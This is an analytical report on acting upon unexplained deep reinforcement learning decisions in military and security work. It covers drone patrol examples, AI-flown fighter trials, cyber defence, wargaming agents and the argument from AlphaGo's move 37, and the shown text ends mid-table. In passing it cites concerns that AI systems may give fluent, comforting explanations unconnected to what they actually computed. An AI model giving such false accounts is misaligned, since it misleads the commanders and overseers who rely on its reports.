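# Acting on Unexplained Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Military and Security Settings

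## What a learned policy is, and what it means for its action to be unexplained

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players of Go and several video games, and that fly small drones faster than champion pilots. Armed forces and security services are interested in such software because much of their work consists of choosing a sequence of actions against an opponent who is also choosing. But the finished network does not explain why it picks one action over another, and often its developers can't either. Whether anyone should act on such a choice when lives, liberty or national security are at stake depends on what exactly is left unexplained, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how the training works.

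### How a policy comes to prefer an action

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step the system receives a description of its situation, the *state*. It takes one of the *actions* open to it, and a scoring rule that the designers wrote returns a number, the *reward*. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. Training searches for a policy that collects the most reward in the long run, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definition of the long run, the *return*:

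G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so training mildly favours speed. A state's *value* is the expected return from following the policy from that state.

Suppose a drone guards the perimeter of a depot. From its base it can fly along the river, the road or the ridge. The designers award points for detecting intruders and deduct points for battery use. The river patrol earns 2 points and the road patrol earns 4, and neither leads to any further points. On the ridge the drone loses 1 point for battery use and detects no intruders, but it reaches an overlook from which a single scan earns 10. The software starts with none of this information. It keeps an estimate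 of the return for each choice, and every estimate starts at zero.

A standard method called Q-learning corrects the estimates after every move. In the form that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking action a in state s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that the action led to, and the term with "max" is the best estimate on file for any action from there. The bracket measures how far the old estimate missed, and α, the learning rate, sets how much of the miss to correct. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, five patrols produce these numbers:

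| Patrol | Route flown | River | Road | Ridge | Scan from overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | River | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Ridge | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | Ridge | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | Ridge | 1 | 2 | 3.63 | 8.75 |

After the third patrol, the ridge has the worst estimate of the three routes because the software scored the flight there before it had any estimate of what the scan was worth. The drone goes back only because training makes it occasionally try routes with low estimates. Each time it returns, the software adds a little more of the overlook's value to the estimate for choosing the ridge at base. After enough patrols of every route, the estimates settle at 2, 4 and 8, and the policy is to take the route with the highest estimate.

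In a table this small, a person can still work out the reason for the ridge by looking one column to the right. But the 8 would be the same whether the overlook scored well because it has a clear view or because whoever wrote the simulator happened to send every intruder up the same gully.

Real tasks have too many possible states for a table. If the state includes wind, battery charge, time of day and a camera image, no computer could list all the combinations, let alone visit them. *Deep* reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, after each batch of experience. Nothing in the process requires any weight to stand for "wind" or "gully".

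The racing drone Swift uses a fairly small learned policy. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained it in simulation, where crashes do no damage. The policy earned reward for moving towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and flying smoothly, and lost 5 points for a crash. Its network receives 31 numbers (the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command) and outputs 4, the total thrust and three rates of turn. It has two hidden layers of 128 nodes and about 21,000 weights. A hundred simulated drones flying in parallel supplied 100 million steps of experience in 50 minutes on one workstation, and the team then refined the policy with about 50 seconds of real flight. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Training drones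 in simulation is common. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System for UAV Control in a Simulated Environment* describes a drone that learned to fly without GPS through rewards and penalties, where engineers would once have programmed its routes.

Swift was trained with two networks, the policy and a "critic" that graded the policy's actions by estimating values. Only the policy goes onto the drone. The drone therefore lacks even the scores available in the patrol example, and it has no record of the return expected from a given command. Although the team had access to every weight, Kaufmann and colleagues offer only hypotheses about why Swift flies differently from human pilots. They suggest that it may turn more tightly than the champions because it optimises over a longer stretch of track than a human pilot plans. They also propose that it faces the next gate later than pilots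 do because it relies on other cues, such as inertial data.

Where a task has an opponent, developers often use *self-play*, in which the policy trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The designers define the problem but leave the policy to find a solution through training. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the Go program AlphaZero learned a superior strategy from the rules alone. It trained without human games or commentary, so the network had no human reasons to learn from.

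### Unexplained, as against surprising, unpredictable, unreliable or secret

An action is *unexplained* when nobody can currently give a faithful account of why the policy chose it, meaning an account of what in fact produced the action. Many definitions of explainability don't require faithfulness. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), following the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim, defines explainability as the ability to explain or represent a system's behaviour in a way that humans can understand. A fluent but false explanation might meet that definition. This is a practical risk because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, language models can mimic human-like explanations without providing the actual ones.

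A system is *opaque* when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. "Unexplained" describes a single action, and someone may still manage to trace a few of an opaque system's actions. Saulières sorts the explanation literature by what is being explained, which may be a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action. Explaining one of these does not necessarily explain the others.

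Writers on military AI tend to conflate this problem with others. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, finds that the word "transparency" is used to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, separates two demands, that AI should do what people expect of it and that it should do so for intelligible reasons, but finer distinctions are still needed.

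A *surprising* action is one that competent human experts would not have chosen. The ridge patrol might well surprise a sergeant, since it burns battery and finds nothing on the way, yet the five-row table explains it completely. The opposite case gets less attention and probably matters more. The network sends the drone down the road, the sergeant would have sent it there too, and so nobody asks for a reason. The action is every bit as unexplained. (AlphaGo's move 37, the most famous example in this field, was surprising and unexplained at once, which may be why people confuse the two.)

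*Predictability* is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do in a given situation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates it with six imaginary self-driving systems, all of which succeed 62.5% of the time. One system's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy the day is, so a passenger can plan around either. The last two fail in no simple pattern, and perhaps in no pattern at all. The passenger can choose sensibly among the six without an explanation of any of them. An action can also be explained but unpredictable. If dice set a drone's patrol schedule, everybody knows why it went to the river, but nobody, including a burglar, could have predicted it. People's sense that they can predict a system is different from their ability to do so, and *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) sets out to measure that sense. One of its participants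 expected a system to seem more predictable simply through experience with it.

*Reliability* is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. The international standard that *Update Opacity* (2026) cites also includes the conditions in its definition. A clear rule can still be unreliable. For example, a rule that flags every vehicle stopping near a fence for more than a minute will flag every breakdown there and miss every intruder on foot. Andrulis and colleagues treat robustness and explainability as separate sources of trust because a system can have either without the other, though they expect more trust where it has both.

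An action can also be unexplained to the person it affects because the policy is secret. A border agency might use a ten-line scoring rule that it refuses to publish, so that it could explain every result but the traveller at the desk could not. By contrast, Swift's team published the reward, inputs, layer sizes and training settings, but the account of its turns still rests on hypotheses.

Aviation offers about the clearest case of an action that is unexplained but none of these other things. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built open-source systems modelled on ACAS X, a family of programs that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. For the version that advises on climbing and descending, they computed a table of scores covering 36.4 million situations and trained nine small networks to imitate it. This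 cut storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks matched the table's advice 94.9% of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer then calculated bounds on every way an encounter could unfold and showed that, within assumed limits on how the aircraft move, none ends in a near collision. Earlier tests had shown that prototype networks behave as intuition suggests, advising a strong right turn when the intruder comes from the left. The code is public and the safe outcome is predictable, but nobody can tell from the weights why the advice changes at one altitude and not fifty feet higher.

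The parallel is limited in two ways. First, the table came from dynamic programming, which solves a fully specified problem by calculation, whereas deep reinforcement learning has to learn a policy from experience. Second, the proof makes the outcome predictable but not the individual advisories, and Julian and Kochenderfer themselves describe the outputs of neural networks as difficult to predict.

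The type of output that goes unexplained also matters. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine an object-recognition program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. Nobody could explain the flag, but it did little harm because the reviewer could check it against the video. A reviewer could not check the ridge patrol this way, because its worth depends on what happens later. Andrulis and colleagues observe that in strategic tasks a decisive action can look disadvantageous for a long time before its advantage shows. This difference is a good reason to follow Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), who ask writers in *Stop Saying "AI"* to name the type of system they mean, since criticisms of one type do not always transfer to another.

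### Not explained yet, or not explainable at all

Wood and Rebera separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it but has too many connections to work through, or when developers retrain it so often that each version is obsolete before anyone finishes reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to understand it. The relevant mathematics may still be unknown, the layers may have no meaning that people can identify, or the system may rewrite its own program during operation, so nobody can tell afterwards which code ran. They conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

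Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, holds nearly the opposite. He argues that people can always understand software through its design and goals and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. He also holds that its mechanism can always be examined, and that power structures create any black boxes that exist. By contrast, *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the opacity of large learned systems is structural and lasting, whatever anyone discloses, and *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) says it is likely that many existing systems may never be capable of transparency.

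Much of this disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Swift's makers know its goal, because they wrote the reward, and they could recompute any of its commands by hand with a calculator and a couple of weeks. Kroll is right about that. His opponents are right that the makers would still be unable to complete the sentence "it turned early because…". But calling a policy's actions unexplainable in principle goes beyond the evidence. Mathematics that nobody knows yet is a matter of time, and the size and complexity that *Brokerage in the Black Box* relies on show that explanation is difficult, not that it is impossible. The exception is the self-rewriting system that keeps no log, because the evidence itself is gone. For most learned policies, "not explained yet" is the safer description. The distinction matters little to an officer with four minutes to decide, but it matters a good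 deal to whoever buys the system, who can insist on logs and pay for research.

A system can also be opaque because the person looking at it lacks the training to understand it. Wood and Rebera take this point from the scholar Jenna Burrell, who calls this form of opacity "technical illiteracy". A ballistics formula is opaque to a recruit but clear to the gunnery instructor, who can teach the recruit to understand it. Lessons would not help with Swift, because its network is opaque even to the people who built it. Of these two cases, only Swift's meets the definition of an unexplained action, which requires that *nobody* can give the account. Still, a unit running an explicable system has much the same problem while no one on shift can follow it.

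### What an explanation gives, and to whom

There are several ways to answer the question of why the drone took the ridge. One is to describe the mechanism, which means listing the numbers that went in and the operations that gave the ridge the highest score. Specialists use the term *simulatability* for a person's ability to follow every such step from input to decision, which *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* explains as being able to "think along" with the system. A person can do this with the patrol table but not with Swift's network. Another way is to identify the features that mattered, for example that the wind and the hour changed the choice and the battery level did not. Some methods of producing this second kind of answer are much more trustworthy than others.

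An answer can also give the action's purpose by saying that training rewarded detections and the ridge earned more of them. The purpose is easy to state because the designers wrote the reward, but it is the same for every action the policy takes, so it does not explain any particular one. Finally, an answer can give a justification, the case that the ridge was the right place to send a drone that night, given the terrain and the intelligence reports. A staff officer can build an excellent justification from the map without knowing what happened in the network. It may be a sound reason to fly the ridge, but it does not explain why the policy chose it. Anyone who treats it as the explanation has made a mistake that will go unnoticed until the policy chooses badly.

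Wood and Rebera note that explanations depend on the user and the task. A developer looking for a fault wants the mechanism. An operator with only seconds to act wants to know which features mattered, with some indication of whether the training covered the situation. Andrulis and colleagues ask that commanders, and other experts in the field with no training in machine learning, be given projections of what may happen next, "what-if" comparisons, an account of the risks, and an indication of how well the model fits the case at hand. Marwala, in *From Black Box to Watchtower*, makes a similar point about diplomats. A forecast that conflict is 70% likely is of some use to them, but it is far more useful if it comes with the reasons for it, the weakest points in the evidence, and the assumptions that drive the result.

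The person affected by the decision is often worse placed than any of these. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines opacity as that person's inability to find out how a system arrived at its output. They need grounds specific enough to contest. Courts and investigators have to assign responsibility after the event, and the roboticist Alan Winfield told Scientific American that after a serious accident it is "simply not acceptable" to tell a judge that nobody understands why the car did what it did. Military lawyers also face the question before the event. The first problem listed in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the sense the law of attack requires, if nobody can explain its outcome.

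## Where learned policies already act or advise in military and security work

AI agents have flown real fighter aircraft since late 2022, in tests where a pilot on board could take over, and at least some of these agents were trained with reinforcement learning. In cyber defence and military planning, learned policies have mostly been used only in simulation. The AI tools that armed forces buy for targeting and surveillance are generally classifiers or language models, so experience with them is only partly relevant to unexplained actions by learned policies.

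### Air combat

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that each flew a simulated F-16 in close one-on-one combat. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that the program from the company Heron Systems outperformed seven rivals, then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force pilot flying in virtual reality. The runner-up separately beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, also 5–0. Both programs used deep reinforcement learning. The runner-up, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), had several policies that each specialised in one aspect of a fight, and another policy that chose which of them should fly. From a log of those choices, an investigator could see which specialised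 policy had control when the jet pulled up, but not why it pulled up.

A simulated jet can do things that would destroy a real one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that DARPA's simulations at first had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added such a rule before the live dogfights.

Those flights used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. DARPA (2023) names four developers whose programs flew on it in the first round. In autumn 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the AI learned from rewards over "billions" of simulations instead of from pilots' reports. This describes reinforcement learning, though it may not fit every developer's program. Ryan Hefron, who managed the work at DARPA, said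 that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation but declined to say who won in the air, because the results are secret. The public therefore knows that the AI flew safely but cannot check how well it fought.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Breaking Defense (2024) adds that the team sometimes completed a change within a day. Anyone trying to explain why the aircraft made a particular turn might therefore have been studying software that was no longer in use.

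Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, is the clearest case of deep reinforcement learning in an operational type of fighter. In May and June 2025 it flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic against a second Gripen with a human pilot. They practised beyond-visual-range combat, in which opponents fight with sensors and long-range missiles before they can see each other. Helsing (2025) says it trained Centaur by self-play, and Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports a total of over 500,000 simulated flight hours. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur, but its announcement includes no scores that outsiders could use to check the claim.

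Several later programmes look similar, but it is harder to establish how their agents learned:

- **Have Remy, late 2025.** Defense One (2026) reports that the X-62A's AI evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile without any action by the pilot. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes training in randomised simulations, which fits reinforcement learning without proving it.
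- **Have Heat, April 2026.** Agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) credits a system for generating agents, called "Supermassive", but gives no training method.
- **VENOM, July 2026.** DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, again without giving the method. Its programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust such agents in real war.
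- **Saab's own agents, November 2026.** These flew a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* says they learn in simulation by continuous evaluation against set objectives. That is close to a definition of reinforcement learning, but Saab also says that it uses "various AI techniques".

In these flights the AI decided how to manoeuvre, but a person decided whether to fire Centaur's weapons. Saab (2025) reports that the agent "cued the pilot to fire". In Have Heat the agent's task was to position the jet for an intercept. Policies in simulators have more freedom. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to fly a jet in a simple two-dimensional game, where shooting is one of its six actions. The policy earns 200 points for hitting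 the target and 100 for hitting the enemy jet, and loses 1,000 for a failed mission. It succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test runs. The game contains no bystanders, so the training could not teach the policy to hold its fire near an airliner.

The pilot of the VENOM F-16 can override the AI with a switch, and Helsing says that Centaur's safety pilot could take back control at any time. The X-62A's safety pilots could also disengage the AI, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. But deciding to take over takes time. Kohler gives the closest approach in those dogfights as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, two jets flying straight at each other would have met in 1.1 seconds. A pilot might just notice a coming collision in that time, but could hardly judge whether an unusual turn was a good one. The cockpit is also an uncomfortable place to supervise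 from. James Wang, who sat in the front seat during a Have Remy flight, described it to Aerospace America as "extremely nauseating".

Future flights may not carry a safety pilot. Saab says its agents could also fly uncrewed aircraft, and Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects operational testing or use within months. An override for an uncrewed jet has to travel by radio, which an enemy will try to jam, so limits that the aircraft enforces by itself become more important. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the X-62A's testers have also tried out such limits.

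### Cyber defence

Policies that respond by themselves are attractive mainly because an intruder can spread through a computer network faster than an analyst can read the alerts. Researchers mostly train and test such policies on simulated networks. In the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2021, entrants supply software to defend a simulated network. The defender in the second challenge could take only five kinds of action: keep watching, examine a computer, remove malicious software, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. Restoring a machine lowered the score because it interrupts the people using it. No human supervised the defender during a run. Several of the strongest entries used deep reinforcement learning.

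On a working network, the organisation would have to write the list and decide which items need a person's approval. It might let the policy isolate an office laptop immediately but require an analyst's approval before the policy acts on a server that feeds a radar. If someone noticed that the laptop was offline, the analyst could reconnect it in minutes. Commercial security products already isolate computers automatically, but generally because a rule or a classifier has found signs of an attack, so a product marketed as AI may contain no learned policy.

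### Wargames and planning

Planning agents work over longer timescales. *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Airbus and the German Army, describes a deep reinforcement learning agent that directs a battalion's attack in a simulator. The agent commands several companies, can call in artillery or helicopters, and gets information only from its own units' scouting. An earlier version chose among 58,000 coded actions at each step. The newer one issues orders of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125, such as an order for two named companies to attack an enemy unit from the left.

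The operator can read and change any order, but an order such as "Attack left" doesn't include a reason, so the operator has to guess why the agent didn't choose the right. Möbius and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the operator can evaluate the AI's reasoning. The agent trains with a critic, as Swift did, and the critic's estimates might have helped the operator. But this critic needs full knowledge of where the enemy is, so nobody could run it in a real battle.

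The agent's reward depends on the outcome of the battle, with no credit for following doctrine. Möbius and colleagues explain that too detailed a reward would force the agent to behave as they expect, so it would never find new strategies. Surprising plans are therefore one of their goals. They also want plans that would work outside the simulator, and I expect most of the trouble to arise there.

 

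*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated. A plan that wins in an unvalidated simulator may win because of a mistake in the simulator, as the ridge patrol might.

Some planning software uses other methods. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* describes a wargaming tool that recommends changes to an existing plan with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by repeated variation and selection. With any of these tools, the commander can reject a recommendation and nothing moves without the commander's approval, but it is difficult to have grounds for either decision. Jeff Druce, a scientist at Charles River Analytics who works on explaining deep reinforcement learning agents,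 complains in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) that the software produces a complex course of action almost instantly and its users cannot see what drove the recommendation.

### What most targeting and surveillance tools are

Probasco and colleagues reviewed a sample of largely American decision-support systems. The techniques they list are mainly computer vision that identifies forces in images, software that spots anomalies such as unusual ship movements, and language models that evaluate intelligence or draft courses of action. They mention reinforcement learning as a topic that a NATO research team was set to investigate. They did not have exact information about how each product works, so some may contain learned policies that their vendors do not advertise.

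Some lessons from these tools apply directly to learned policies. A classifier can fail when its inputs differ from its training data, and so can a policy. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston and might do badly in Germany. Operators also tend to use a tool for tasks on which nobody has tested it. Error rates are harder to measure for a policy than for a classifier. People can label a thousand photographs as "tank" or "no tank" and count the mistakes, but nobody has a list of the correct moves in a battle, and a move that no expert would have considered is especially hard to judge. A policy's actions also change the situations it has to handle next, so one bad choice can lead to situations that its training didn't cover.

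Language-model agents are a partial case because reinforcement learning is only part of their training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then often use reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving answers that people prefer or for completing tasks. Probasco and colleagues describe product demonstrations in which such a model drafts courses of action and sends commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. The model can also give reasons when asked, so people can question it more easily than Swift, but they may also more easily believe it when it is wrong.

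### Five cases

The systems above differ most in how long people have to decide, whether they can reverse the action, and who gets hurt if it is wrong. Five cases cover most of that range. In each, we assume a learned policy has chosen the action and nobody can explain the choice.

| Case | Time available | Reversibility | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile intercept | Seconds | None after launch | The ship's crew, and anyone in an aircraft mistaken for a missile |
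| Dogfight manoeuvre | About a second | The next manoeuvre can often correct it, but not after a collision | The pilots on both sides |
| Cutting a computer off a network | Seconds to minutes | Usually high, apart from lost work | Its users and whoever depends on it |
| Surprising course of action for a brigade | Hours to days | High until the troops move, then falling | Several thousand soldiers, and civilians nearby |
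| Selecting a person to be searched or attacked | Minutes for a search, seconds to days for an attack | Partial for a search, none for a killing | The person selected, and bystanders in an attack |

In the missile case, a warship's radar detects a fast, low-flying object approaching, and the policy assigns an interceptor to it. Navies have let automatic guns fire at such targets under programmed rules for decades, so the learned policy is the new element. The captain can restrict the policy beforehand but has little time to do so after the alarm. Holding fire by default is no safer, because a hit on the ship is also irreversible.

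The dogfight policy breaks away from an opponent when any trained pilot would have turned toward it. If the aircraft is uncrewed, its own side mainly risks losing money and failing the mission. The network policy isolates a server even though an analyst can see nothing wrong with it. An hour's interruption hardly matters if the server holds canteen menus, but it could kill people if the server relays air-raid warnings.

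In the brigade case, the policy's plan sends the main force through a marsh instead of along the road the staff recommended. The staff have a night to test the plan. The commander formally makes the decision, and the soldiers, who bear most of the risk, have no say in it.

In the last case, a policy at a border picks a traveller from a queue to be searched, or a policy in a headquarters puts a man on a list for attack. Classifiers do much of this selection today, but a policy could learn it from the results of earlier searches or strikes. An apology and compensation can repair some of the harm of a needless search. The traveller can also demand a reason on the spot, whereas the man on the list probably does not know that anyone has made a decision about him.

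## The argument for acting on moves that nobody can explain

The best-known argument for acting on a military AI's unexplained decision, such as sending a brigade through a marsh, comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with neural networks trained first on human games and then on games against itself. It won the first game, and in the second it made a move that several writers on war now treat as an example of what AI could offer a general.

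### Move 37

The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players rarely do this on the fifth line, because it lets the opponent secure a lot of territory underneath. One commentator called it "totally unthinkable". *From games to biology and beyond*, by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, was a judge at the match. He could not explain his rejection of the move any better than DeepMind could explain the move. *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Thomas Simpson, quotes his reaction: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad."

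Google, DeepMind's owner, reported after the match that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said this estimate came from AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo had learned from expert games which moves people tend to play, so the figure measures how surprising the move was, not how good it was. Most moves that experts almost never play are bad. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so people can find such moves too.

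Opinion of the move changed as the game went on. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Fan Hui came to admire how it made all the earlier stones work together, though Simpson notes that some observers thought the game stayed balanced for a long time. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and players have studied the move ever since. Their analyses justify the move but don't establish why AlphaGo chose it. A full record of the search might not explain the choice either. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* reports that an expert at a US Army War College conference described such a record as "so big that no human can look through it".

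### Simpson's duty to comply

Simpson says that move 37 had "unpredictable brilliance". In this report's terms, the move was surprising and unexplained, and it turned out well. He finds the same quality in other programs. Libratus beat professional poker players with betting tactics that most of them consider poor, and AlphaZero would sacrifice its queen in chess for a better position. The winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials favoured head-on gun attacks, which air forces forbid in training because the two aircraft may collide.

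He then imagines a decision-support system that recommends sending a tank into a town where an army would normally send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable among buildings, but the system may have calculated that there are probably no enemy infantry nearby, and that a tank is fast enough to dislodge the enemy from positions it is still preparing near a bridge on the far side of town. If the software doesn't show the commander those estimates, she sees only a plan that looks likely to get the crew killed. She can reject it and defend her decision by the accepted principles of her profession, but she then gives up whatever advantage the plan had.

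She can't tell from those principles whether this plan is an exception to them. According to Simpson, she can judge it only by how reliable the system's recommendations are in general, and establishing that is mainly the job of the institutions that tested and approved the system. The Lieber Institute takes a similar view of the law, under which the state decides whether the systems it acquires are acceptable and commanders may assume that it has done so properly. The commander's own duty is to achieve the objective with as little risk as possible to her soldiers and to civilians. A patient may accept a worse treatment to know the reasons for it, but Simpson thinks a commander may not put other people's lives at greater risk to get an explanation. So if the recommendation would serve her objective and protect people better, "and this is known within their military", she has a duty to comply.

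He acknowledges that the duty is painful, because a surprising plan nearly always makes some soldiers safer and puts others in more danger, possibly without either group finding out.

Most of the difficulty lies in the condition about knowledge. The institutions can know how the system performs on average, but the commander has to decide about one plan. People call a surprising move "brilliant" after it has worked, but on the night of the decision, a brilliant plan and a terrible one may look the same to her. Simpson accepts this and adds that even afterwards nobody can find out how the rejected alternative would have gone.

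### Hill and Blair's dilemma, and Sherman at Vicksburg

Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. In *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), they expect advanced AI to produce strategies far better than any human's in some complex domains, because it can find patterns in enormous amounts of data and explore by self-play without human habits. They also expect that nobody will be able to check its explanations in time. A system might give a comforting story unconnected to what it computed, which they compare to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Commanders will then either act on advice they don't understand or reject it "and risk being beaten by an AI-enabled adversary".

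Their dilemma depends on the claim that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the less commanders will understand it at first. They call the relationship inversely proportional, but they support it with examples rather than measurements, chiefly move 37 and the unusual play of AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II.

In other examples, however, people can make sense of the unusual choices. Andrulis and colleagues quote a top player of the video game Dota 2 on the tactics of OpenAI Five, a team of learned policies. He said he had never seen anyone play like that, but that when he watched it, "it clicks in my head", and he began to copy it. Breaking Defense gives Amazon's warehouses as an example of alien thinking. They put paper towels next to ketchup, and laptops on whatever shelf is free. This looks absurd, but it is easy to explain. A computer records where everything is,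 so nobody has to waste time sorting it. This leaves the more modest claim that a plan that breaks the usual rules takes longer to check, and in war there may not be time to check it.

Hill and Blair compare the commander to William Tecumseh Sherman in 1863. Ulysses S. Grant planned to cross the Mississippi, leave his supply lines behind and attack Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman thought the plan was a trap, but he knew and trusted Grant, so he did his part, and the city fell.

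*The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant* gives more detail. Sherman came to headquarters and objected privately that the army would have a large river behind it and fortified enemy positions above and below, and that armies should move from a guarded base of supplies. He proposed returning to Memphis and starting again from there. Grant answered that the country was disheartened, an election had gone badly and volunteering had stopped in most of the North. He said a retreat to Memphis would discourage people so much that there would be neither men nor supplies for the base. Sherman then put his objections in a letter to Grant's adjutant. Grant read it but kept his plan and never replied.

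The plan therefore surprised Sherman, but it had been explained to him. He had asked why, and the answer was a political consideration that his military axiom left out. He also had plenty of evidence about Grant. In a later account reproduced by House Divided, a Civil War archive at Dickinson College, Sherman says he still has many of Grant's handwritten notes, some of which specify even the food and tools to carry. And Sherman had to follow orders, but the commander in the dilemma has the authority to refuse, so his reason for obeying doesn't apply to her.

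Hill and Blair answer part of this well. They argue that the conversation didn't persuade Sherman, who went on opposing the plan, so his cooperation must have rested more on trust in Grant than on the explanation. That is probably right, but it leaves open what would justify similar trust in a policy. They suggest having independently built AIs check one another. Vicksburg is also a weaker example of a brilliant plan proved right than it looks. Grant writes that his army, of fewer than 43,000 men, was "fortunate, to say the least" to meet more than 60,000 opponents piecemeal. Sherman may have judged the odds correctly even though the gamble succeeded.

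### The argument as premises

Put together, the case for acting runs as follows:

1. The policy chooses better than people do.
2. Much of its advantage lies in actions that people would reject.
3. Its record in games and simulation carries over to war.
4. Its users can know that it does.
5. An adversary will act on such advice if we do not.

If all five hold, a commander who insists on an explanation will lose battles and lives that she could have saved.

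### Whether the policy does better, and where

Whether a move is "better" depends on what the designers chose to reward. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so Simpson points out that it would take a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one. He thinks this explains some of its odd-looking moves. This is harmless in Go, but a planning policy with the same kind of reward would lose half the brigade for a 90% chance of taking a bridge rather than lose a dozen soldiers for an 89% chance. Designers can deduct points for casualties, but someone must decide how many points. Breaking Defense gives the example of deciding how many American soldiers' deaths to accept in order to save 100 civilian lives. A commander might disagree with the answer and never learn that her plan depends on it.

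A good overall record also doesn't show that the surprising actions are the good ones. Suppose an army replays each of 100 exercises twice in a simulator, once with the system's plan and once with the staff's. The staff find the system's plan reasonable in 90 of the exercises and would have rejected it in the other 10.

| Plan used | Successes in 90 ordinary cases | Successes in 10 surprising cases | Total |
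|---|---|---|---|
| System's | 66 | 4 | 70 |
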